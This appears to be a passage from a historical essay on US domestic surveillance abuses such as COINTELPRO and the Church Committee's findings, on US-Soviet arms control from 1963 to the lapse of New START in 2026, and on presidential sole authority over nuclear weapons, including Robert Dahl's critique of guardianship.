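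COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", did the most direct harm. According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, the FBI started it against the Communist Party in 1956 and extended it to the Socialist Workers in 1961, the Klan in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the New Left in 1968. Agents wrote anonymous letters to get people fired or break up their marriages. They falsely labeled members of violent groups as informants, which could get those members attacked. One letter told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers, a militant black party, planned to kill him. The FBI wrote in a memorandum that this might cause him to "take retaliatory action". The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists the program's purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence and "maintaining the existing social and political order".

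The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. ran from late 1963 until his death in 1968. In August 1963 the bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division reported that Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement had been an "obvious failure". Hoover disagreed, and within days, after King's speech at the March on Washington, the same division called King the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap that October. Agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. FBI officials planned to choose his successor as a national leader. In early 1968, though King was still peaceful, the FBI targeted him because of what he might do later, and headquarters told its field offices that he might abandon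 nonviolence and unite black nationalists behind him.

### How the purpose widened

Most of these programs began with a narrow aim. The CIA opened mail to find Soviet agents, and COINTELPRO's first target was the Communist Party USA, which had close ties to Moscow. Tom Huston, a White House aide who coordinated a 1970 plan for more illegal spying at home, told the Church Committee the risk was that agents would move from the "kid with a bomb" to one with a picket sign, and then to one with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

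The word "subversion" made this drift easy because no law defined it. Robert Jackson, Roosevelt's attorney general, had warned in 1940 that it lacked the definite standards that exist for murder or larceny. Without such standards, an agent could never prove that an organization was free of Communist influence. In 1964 the FBI's New York office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a Communist sympathizer. Headquarters ordered the office to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either. The bureau investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for more than twenty-five years, although an agent had reported in the first year that the organization tended to avoid Communists.

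Presidents of both parties wanted the information that domestic surveillance produced. Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy. Truman received reports on labor unions' negotiating plans, and Eisenhower on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt. Kennedy's administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member and a Washington law firm. Johnson ordered checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and Nixon's wiretaps picked up information about a Supreme Court justice.

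These requests also affected what the agencies reported. Johnson already believed that Communists were influential in the antiwar movement, and the FBI's reports stressed the Communists' efforts and played down the fact that they controlled few protesters. The CIA started CHAOS to look for foreign direction of the protests, and it repeatedly told the White House that it had found no significant evidence of any. Johnson and then Nixon asked it to look harder.

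Because the programs were secret, nobody outside the agencies could stop them. Congress seldom asked what its money paid for, and people could not sue over surveillance they did not know about. Agency officials worried about "flap potential", their term for the embarrassment if a program became public. William Sullivan, who ran FBI intelligence for ten years, testified that he never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was legal. The agencies also hid things from presidents. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI falsely told Nixon in a signed document that mail opening had stopped, and proposed resuming it. Nixon approved the proposal and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters.

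### How it came out

The public learned about the programs from leaks and a burglary before Congress investigated. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in army intelligence, revealed the army's political files in a magazine article. The committee later learned that army agents had attended a children's Halloween party in Washington because they thought a local "dissident" might be there.

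On the night of March 8, 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took nearly all its files. They mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One memorandum urged more interviews with activists to "enhance the paranoia" and convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another document used the term COINTELPRO without explanation. Hoover ended the program in April, but the public did not learn what it was until Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for the records and began to receive them in December 1973.

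On December 22, 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had illegally spied on Americans. The Senate created the Church Committee the next month by 82 votes to 4, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. The House set up its own inquiry, which Otis Pike of New York came to lead. The House voted to keep Pike's report secret, but the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, published much of it in February 1976.

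Senator Philip Hart of Michigan told a hearing that his children had described the FBI's activities to him for years, and that he had wrongly assured them it couldn't be happening. The NSA alarmed Church most. In a television interview quoted in the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), he said he knew "the capacity that is there to make tyranny total in America". An official history that the NSA released in 2013 shows that his own name had been on the MINARET watch list.

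The committee was looking for abuses, so its examples can't show what FBI agents typically did. The counts are more reliable because most came from the agencies' own records and testimony.

### The repairs

In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. It did not rule on surveillance of foreign powers. That year it also dismissed a lawsuit against the army's surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show a specific injury. People who were merely afraid to speak or join a group therefore had little chance in court.

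Congress created permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. Edward Levi, President Ford's attorney general, issued guidelines in 1976 that allowed a full domestic security investigation only where specific facts suggested that a person or group might use force or violence in violation of federal law. This came close to the Church Committee's goal of an FBI that investigated conduct rather than ideas. The number of such investigations fell from about 21,000 in mid-1973 to around 600 by September 1976.

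Presidents had claimed the power to wiretap foreign agents on their own authority. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 instead required the government to persuade a judge on a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The government could not treat an American as an agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or protest. The court met in secret and heard only the government's side.

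Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) describes the result as a change from routine illegal surveillance to surveillance as an exception, with legal permission and real oversight. That seems right for the late 1970s. But Levi's guidelines were a weaker protection than the 1978 act because any attorney general could rewrite them without Congress, and William French Smith loosened them in 1983. Congress debated a legal charter for the FBI but never passed one.

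### What the Venona decrypts justify

Counterespionage could help avoid a nuclear war if it kept Soviet spies from learning how to destroy American forces or hide preparations for an attack. The Venona decrypts are the best evidence that such spies existed.

Soviet clerks turned messages into numbers with a codebook and then added random digits from a pad. The cipher is unbreakable if no page of the pad is used twice. But in early 1942, the center that printed the pads duplicated more than 35,000 pages. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the army, found signs of this in 1943 while comparing Soviet trade messages. Cryptanalysts then matched messages that shared a page and worked out the added digits. To read the code underneath, Meredith Gardner, a linguist, slowly reconstructed the codebook. In December 1946 he read a two-year-old message listing scientists on the Manhattan Project.

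NSA's *The Venona Story* (2019) counts about 3,000 translated messages, in which Soviet officers claimed several hundred people in the United States as assets or contacts. Venona leads exposed Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Greenglass's brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. Analysts could read 49 percent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 1.8 percent of those from 1942. Many cover names remain unidentified, and a "contact" might not have known he was talking to a spy. But according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the historian Ellen Schrecker, a leading critic of the anti-Communist investigations, accepts that the messages established the guilt of many prominent suspects.

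William Weisband's case comes closest to a link with nuclear war. He spoke Russian, worked alongside Gardner's team and reported to the KGB. The FBI found him in 1950 by questioning a former Soviet agent whom Venona had helped identify. NSA says he did "very grave damage" to American codebreaking against the Soviet Union. A government that can't read its adversary's messages has less warning of an attack and more reason to assume the worst in a crisis. Catching Weisband therefore plausibly made the country safer, although nobody can show that it prevented a war.

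Venona is a much weaker defense of the loyalty program. The FBI learned of the decrypts around September 1947, about six months after Truman's order, and it found the most important spies through codebreaking, defectors and detective work. The program's focus on the Communist Party made some sense, since the party had helped Soviet intelligence find recruits. But Benson and Warner cite an estimate of 50,000 to 75,000 members before the war. Even if all of the several hundred Soviet assets and contacts had belonged to the party, they would have made up only about 1 percent of it. Membership was therefore a poor reason to dismiss a clerk, though it was a reason to look closely at someone with access to secrets.

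SHAMROCK was easier to justify than the other secret programs, because Soviet intelligence officers sent their important messages over commercial telegraph lines. Venona depended on the army's copies of such telegrams. The government could have kept collecting foreign governments' messages without also taking those of private Americans. Mail opening had a similar aim but produced less. The CIA's inspector general reviewed the program in 1969 and found no recent evidence of significant leads.

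The remaining programs had little to do with Soviet espionage. COINTELPRO began in 1956, after the Communist Party had lost most of its members, and the FBI later used it against people with no known link to a foreign power. CHAOS and MINARET were partly meant to find foreign influence on protesters. Foreign control of the antiwar movement would have been serious, but presidents continued the searches after the CIA reported finding none.

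The FBI's broader investigations of "subversives" also produced little. The Church Committee counted more than 500,000 between 1960 and 1974, a figure that includes separate leads in the same case. Their main legal grounds were the laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow, but nobody had been prosecuted under those laws since 1957. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since an agency that watches spies may prefer not to arrest them. But congressional auditors looked at 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 and found that only about 2 percent had given the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the auditors should have looked at groups as well as individuals. Its informants did stop some violence, including a plan to dynamite two city blocks, which is a good argument for investigating people suspected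 of planning such attacks.

This work also occupied agents who could have been watching Soviet officials, whose number in the United States rose from 333 in 1961 to 1,079 by early 1975. In fiscal 1976 the FBI budgeted over $7 million for domestic security informants, more than twice what it spent on informants against organized crime.

The government had ended all six secret programs by 1976, while the Soviet arsenal was still growing, and deterrence held for the rest of the Cold War. This is modest evidence that the programs were unnecessary by the 1970s. It is weaker evidence about the late 1940s, when Soviet spies had recently been inside the Manhattan Project.

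Keeping Venona secret also did harm. Weisband had probably warned Moscow by 1947, and Kim Philby, a British liaison officer who spied for the Soviet Union, regularly received translations in Washington from 1949. Moscow thus knew about the codebreaking decades before the American public was officially told in 1995. The secrecy probably also spared Theodore Hall, the Los Alamos physicist, from prosecution. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who led an inquiry into government secrecy, thought that releasing the messages in 1950 would have convinced the left that the spying was real and prevented the excesses of McCarthyism. History News Network argues that secrecy had some value because it kept Moscow unsure which cables the Americans had read. Moynihan may also have been too hopeful, since people who distrusted the FBI in 1950 might not have believed partial decrypts that the government had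 chosen to release.

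## Arms control and détente as a less militarizing route, 1963 to 2026

While the FBI and CIA were opening letters, the American and Soviet governments were also negotiating to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The agreements they reached from 1963 onward were more modest than the Baruch Plan of 1946 and let both countries keep nuclear weapons. They are the main candidate for a policy that might have provided safety with less political harm, because limiting missiles doesn't require reading citizens' mail.

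### From the hotline to START

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. The agreement did not limit weapons, so it required no verification.

That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Such tests are hard to hide, so each country could watch for violations with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes, because the negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three at most. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out more tests after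 the treaty than before it, but the treaty greatly reduced fallout. Sakharov, by his own account, had suggested such a partial ban to Soviet officials in 1962.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material stayed in civilian use. The nuclear powers promised in return to "pursue negotiations" on ending the arms race (quoted in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*), but the treaty gave nobody the job of checking that they did.

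In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The first froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and on submarines, for five years. The Soviet Union had about 2,350 and the United States about 1,700. Washington accepted the gap partly because the freeze left out bombers, of which it had more.

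The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A country with good missile defenses might be tempted to strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles and shoot down the few fired in return. Its rival would probably respond by building more missiles. The two governments avoided this by agreeing to leave their own populations exposed to missile attack.

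Both SALT agreements relied on what diplomats called "national technical means". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* defines these as classified ways of collecting data such as satellite images and the signals that missiles transmit during tests. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 introduced large-scale on-site inspection. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty did not cover the warheads, so each country could keep the nuclear material. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, to check what came through the gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at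 a plant in Utah.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) extended this kind of inspection to long-range forces in 1991. It allowed each country 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, although its counting rules understated the number of warheads on bombers. New START, which replaced it in 2011, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

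### Warheads and money

SALT I limited the number of launchers, so either country could still add warheads to its existing missiles. The United States had begun doing this in 1970 with missiles that could send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union followed a few years later.

The table's figures for strategic (long-range) warheads come from Defense Department reports, in a compilation hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The classified estimates were probably higher, according to the compilation. The totals, which include short-range weapons, come from *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a list republished by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

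| Year | US strategic | Soviet strategic | US total | Soviet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 26,662 | 11,643 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 27,912 | 14,478 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 27,826 | 19,055 |
| 1978 | 9,000 | over 4,000 | 24,826 | 25,393 |
| 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 23,464 | 32,049 |

The United States increased its strategic warheads by more than half in the six years after SALT I, and the Soviet Union nearly tripled its own in nine. Putting more warheads on each missile also made the balance less stable. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all its missiles and still leave 500 enemy missiles. If every missile carries three, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left. Henry Kissinger,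 who negotiated SALT I for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about multiple warheads when he could still have tried to prevent them.

The turning points in the total stockpiles also did not coincide with the agreements. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the American stockpile peaked at 31,700 in 1966, before any treaty limited the arsenal, and the Soviet stockpile peaked at over 40,700 in 1986, fourteen years after SALT I. The deep cuts came with the end of the Cold War. The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 5,113 in 2009, according to Pentagon figures in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. Treaties account for only part of that decline. In autumn 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or any inspection.

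According to the official budget tables, American defense spending fell from about 8 percent of GDP in 1969 to 6.5 percent in 1972 and 4.5 percent in 1979. The end of the Vietnam War accounted for much of the decline, more than half of which came by 1973. After 1979, spending rose to about 6 percent by 1986.

Soviet figures are much less certain, because the published defense budget covered only a fraction of the real cost. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defense burden from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent, mainly because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make. By the mid-1980s it put the share at about 15 percent or more. In 1983 it also concluded that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since 1976, with weapons purchases almost flat. Détente could explain the slowdown, but so could a struggling economy. By these figures, the agreements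 of the 1970s didn't demilitarize either country, but they may have prevented an expensive race in missile defenses that might have led to still larger arsenals.

### Agreements that opened closed societies

The political case for arms control is stronger than the budgetary one. Soviet governments had refused serious inspection for forty years, but under the INF Treaty American officers walked around Soviet missile bases that the United States had seen only from above. Even before the treaty, in 1986, American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site with the agreement of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1989 the group brought Americans to the Mayak plutonium plant, whose 1957 explosion Moscow had only just admitted.

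Gorbachev had his own reasons for opening up the country, so the treaties were not the only cause. But arms control gave him a security argument for openness, which earlier Soviet leaders had seen only as a danger.

The Helsinki Final Act, which thirty-five countries signed on August 1, 1975, was a broader bargain. Moscow got a Western statement that Europe's postwar borders were inviolable, and in exchange it accepted passages on human rights, reuniting families and the freer movement of people and information. The Act wasn't legally binding, but Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and dissidents could now ask the government to respect a text that Brezhnev had signed. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in May 1976 to record violations, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Act in January 1977.

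The Helsinki Final Act gave Soviet dissidents little protection. A Soviet court sentenced Yuri Orlov, the founder of the Moscow Helsinki Group, to seven years in a labor camp in 1978, and the group's few members who were still free disbanded it in 1982. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Act helped end Communist rule anyway, because dissidents could pass their evidence of abuses to Western governments, which raised it at later conferences. This seems plausible, although the Communist regimes in Eastern Europe fell only after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them.

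Scientists from both sides had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such contacts brought ideas about arms control into Soviet policy, including the case against missile defenses. The events leading to the INF Treaty fit his argument well. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. In February 1987 Sakharov, recently back from exile, told an international forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop insisting on limits to the shield as a condition for missile cuts, because the shield would never work against a determined attacker. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that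 condition for intermediate-range missiles, which made the treaty possible.

The timing doesn't prove that Sakharov changed Gorbachev's mind. Gorbachev's own scientific advisers had been saying similar things, and he needed relief from military spending. But those advisers had also spent years talking to American colleagues. Soviet secrecy rules would normally have prevented these conversations, so governments had to relax the rules.

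### What détente left closed

Satellites let the two countries make agreements without inspectors, but they also left the evidence with intelligence agencies. The United States did not publicly confirm until 1978 that it photographed Soviet missiles from satellites, and the agency that ran the satellites remained secret until 1992. When critics accused Moscow of cheating in the 1970s, voters could not examine the photographs. The secrecy predated SALT, since Washington had built the satellites for intelligence and targeting and would have kept the satellites without a treaty. But SALT meant that citizens had to judge a treaty on evidence they could not see, as they had with Kennedy's missile claims in 1960.

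The historian Jeremi Suri has a more basic objection. In *Power and Protest* (2003), he argues that détente had a social origin. According to the Wilson Center's summary, protest threatened leaders in both blocs by the late 1960s, and they turned to each other partly because of it. Carlin, in *The Big Picture*, mentions unrest in Berkeley, Prague, Paris, Berlin and Beijing. The synopsis at Powell's goes further, saying that détente was meant to protect the existing political order and repress movements for change, and that it "gradually isolated politics from the public".

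Some of the record supports him. Kissinger settled major parts of SALT in private talks with the Soviet ambassador, sometimes without telling the official American negotiators. Leaders who recognized each other's spheres also had less reason to encourage each other's dissidents. The Nixon administration approved the plan for more illegal domestic spying in 1970, while the SALT talks were under way, so better relations with Moscow didn't make it more relaxed at home.

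But protest can't explain the hotline and the test ban, which came five years before the upheavals of 1968. A simpler explanation for SALT is that the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and neither side could hope to disarm the other. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in an interview excerpted in Five Books' *Books by Jeremi Suri*, says that Suri's work shows leaders had other motives too, without discrediting the view that they wanted to lower the risk of nuclear war, and that seems right. Helsinki turned out badly for the leaders who wanted quiet, because it gave their critics a text to organize around.

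American hawks argued that Moscow had exploited détente. Senator Henry Jackson complained that SALT I gave the Soviet Union more launchers. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, but in 1976 he co-founded the Committee on the Present Danger to warn of a Soviet drive for superiority. The hawks pointed to Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola and Ethiopia, the Western loans and technology Moscow had received, and large new Soviet missiles. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 seemed to prove them right, and the Senate never ratified SALT II, which had been signed that June and set broader limits.

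The warhead totals partly support the hawks, since the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in 1978. Their best evidence emerged later. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. But the hawks exaggerated Soviet strength. The CIA found in 1983 that Soviet arms purchases had barely grown since 1976, which contradicts the picture of an accelerating build-up, and the United States had added over 3,000 strategic warheads of its own between 1972 and 1978. The cheating on biological weapons is an argument for inspections, which Moscow later accepted under the INF Treaty.

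### A supplement to deterrence

No agreement between the superpowers required either to give up its ability to retaliate. The ABM Treaty protected that ability by limiting the defenses that might have blocked a retaliatory strike. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had set out this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Its aims, which did not require abolishing nuclear weapons, were to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for.

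Deeper cuts make cheating a bigger problem. A country that secretly kept 100 extra warheads under New START would have gained little, because its rival still had 1,550. If both had promised to keep none, 100 hidden warheads could decide a war. Each side would then need near-perfect inspection, an objection the American Joint Chiefs had already raised in the 1940s.

For countries that gave up nuclear weapons or never built them, arms control came closer to replacing deterrence. Sweden had a weapons program and no nuclear ally, but it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the program up. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. West Germany and Japan also stayed non-nuclear, but they were under American protection and so still relied on deterrence.

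Arms control therefore could not have removed the need for warning systems, guarded weapons and some military secrets. It did not change the president's sole authority to launch or stop the false alarms of the early 1980s. But it could reduce how much each government had to guess about the other. It could most easily replace institutions built on guesswork, such as blanket secrecy about numbers and spending based on the worst case. The replacement was incomplete and depended on Moscow and Washington continuing to agree.

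### The treaties come apart

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defenses against smaller states such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. New START was then the only remaining treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in inspections and data exchanges but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he demanded an end to American support for Ukraine before resuming. The State Department later found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024 but had not committed a large-scale violation.

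In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Trump called it a good idea, then told the *New York Times* in January, "if it expires, it expires". The treaty lapsed on February 5, 2026, without an American reply. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington wants a new treaty that covers Russia's short-range weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

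Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) calls this the first time since the early 1970s with neither binding limits nor a new agreement under negotiation. That is more careful than the Federation of American Scientists' description of it as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic weapons, because the SALT I freeze ran out in 1977 and SALT II never took effect. Even so, there was an earlier gap from late 1983 to early 1985, when Moscow had walked out of the talks, though the ABM Treaty was still in force and both governments broadly observed SALT II. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, a Russian newspaper article from October 2026, lists treaties, unwritten understandings and talks as all missing now. Lavrov's conditional promise is the nearest thing to an exception.

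The United States and Russia could each deploy more warheads quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could go from 400 to 800 warheads on its land-based missiles, though this would take years, and add 400 to 500 on submarines within many months. It could load its bombers in days or weeks. Russia could add around 400 warheads on land and 200 to 300 at sea. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, but the federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

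Secrecy has already increased. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the end of the treaty removed official data on American and Russian deployments from public debate, and that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open. Britain, for example, stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number in usable stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year.

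Other parts of the arms control system have also weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended this year without an agreed document, and that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Measures that don't limit weapons have lasted best. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war remains in force, and American and Russian centers still notify each other of missile launches.

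On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no talks on reductions. Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five older nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. By late November no three-way consultations were scheduled, according to a Kremlin aide in Life.ru's *Ушаков*.

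China has long refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that Xi's statement left this condition out, which was the one hint of movement. China has about 620 warheads, against roughly 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile, so equal warhead limits would either let China build far more or require Russia and the United States to cut drastically. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that all three could voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. With no inspectors, each government would have to check the others mainly by satellite, as in 1972, and decide how much of the evidence to show its own public.

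## Who controls the weapons: guardianship against democracy

None of the arms control treaties changed who could order an American nuclear attack. The president can order one alone, and neither Congress nor the secretary of defense can veto it. This sole authority began as a restraint on the generals on August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman stopped the army from dropping a third bomb without his express permission. No statute spells it out, and it rests on the president's role as commander in chief and on later practice.

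### From warning to launch

If satellites detected missiles heading for the United States, a decision to retaliate would go roughly like this:

1. Officers at the warning centers compare satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real.
2. Commanders brief the president, probably by telephone, on the attack and the possible responses.
3. The president picks one of several prepared war plans. A military aide always stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds the plans and the means to send an order.
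4. The president reads out a code from a card to prove who is speaking.
5. A military command center sends a short coded order to the launch crews, who check it and fire.

Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to arrive, and Moscow could have called them back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, gives the flight time of an intercontinental missile as about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might need less than half that. American missiles have to leave their silos before the enemy's warheads land, and detecting the attack, reaching the president and sending the order take up most of the half hour. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, puts the time left for the president to decide at five minutes.

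One person in Washington is also an easy target. In 1957 Eisenhower therefore approved orders that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. The government did not release the details until the 1990s.

Weapons in the field raised the opposite worry, that somebody might use one without permission. By the late 1950s, allied pilots in Europe sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by very few Americans. In 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These electronic locks keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The armed forces later fitted them to other weapons, but submarine missiles had none during the Cold War, so a crew acting together could have launched its missiles on its own.

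Locking nuclear weapons conflicts with delegating authority to fire them. A commander who has permission to fire but no code cannot use the weapon, and if only the president had the codes, killing him would disarm the country. Military commands therefore held the codes. The president's card identifies him but does not unlock any weapon, so his monopoly on their use depends on officers following procedure.

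### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wrote in 1953 that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). He returned to the problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship is his term for rule by a minority claiming superior knowledge and virtue. In March 1985 he presented the argument in Chile, then under military rule. In the published lecture (Dahl 1985, in *Las armas nucleares*), he traces the idea of guardianship from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's theory of the party.

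Dahl thought the case for guardianship was strongest for nuclear weapons policy, since few policies are as complex and none could harm so many people. A true guardian would need to understand what is morally right and how the world works, and put the public good ahead of personal interest.

Dahl first replies that nuclear policy depends on moral questions, such as whether a government may threaten a war it could never justify fighting, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. The American Catholic bishops addressed such questions in a 1983 letter, which condemned starting a nuclear war and even retaliating against enemy cities after the enemy had destroyed American ones. Knowing how missiles work doesn't help anyone decide whether the bishops were right. Dahl suspected that specialist training might even dull a person's moral sense.

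He also doubted that experts judge risk better than other people. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first program, but most choose the second when the experimenters describe the same outcomes as deaths. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

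Dahl then imagined two nuclear strategies. Under the first, war is less likely but would kill nearly all Americans, while under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. Experts cannot settle which is better, because the choice depends on how much weight a person gives to the worst outcome.

The actual guardians had also made practical mistakes. They put multiple warheads on missiles over critics' objections, a step Kissinger later regretted. In 1982 the North American air defense warning center still had no reliable emergency power supply. The official responsible for the nuclear football from Johnson's presidency to Carter's wrote that no president could open it, because only military aides and the head of the White House military office knew the combination.

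These examples support a weaker conclusion than Dahl's. Many critics of multiple warheads were scientists and senators, so the case supports open argument among informed people more than the judgment of ordinary voters, who are just as easily misled by wording. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That is true, but Dahl answered that nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose and train such people, or to remove those who turn out badly.

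Dahl believed that control of nuclear weapons had already passed to guardians. He argued that citizens delegate authority only if they understand enough to set the terms. Otherwise they have given it away, or "alienated" it, even if elections continue. In passages quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, he wrote that Americans had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance" and was unsure how they could recover "a control that in fact we have never had". He was more moderate in his lecture, where he granted that American nuclear officials remained partly under political control and might respond to public opinion.

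Dahl looked to better-informed citizens for remedies. Schaefer (1986), in *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, says Dahl wanted to use new technology to spread information in a form that everyone could understand. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), Dahl wrote that the aim was for citizens to be able to judge either the issues themselves or the terms on which to delegate them safely. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed that about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, study an issue for up to a year and then announce their conclusions.

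Foreign Policy In Focus dismisses his ideas as tweaking because they leave the weapons in place. Secrecy is a more immediate obstacle, since a citizens' panel could not judge war plans without seeing them. A panel might still usefully consider how many missiles to buy or whether the country should ever use nuclear weapons first, but it could not take part in a decision that had to be made in five minutes.

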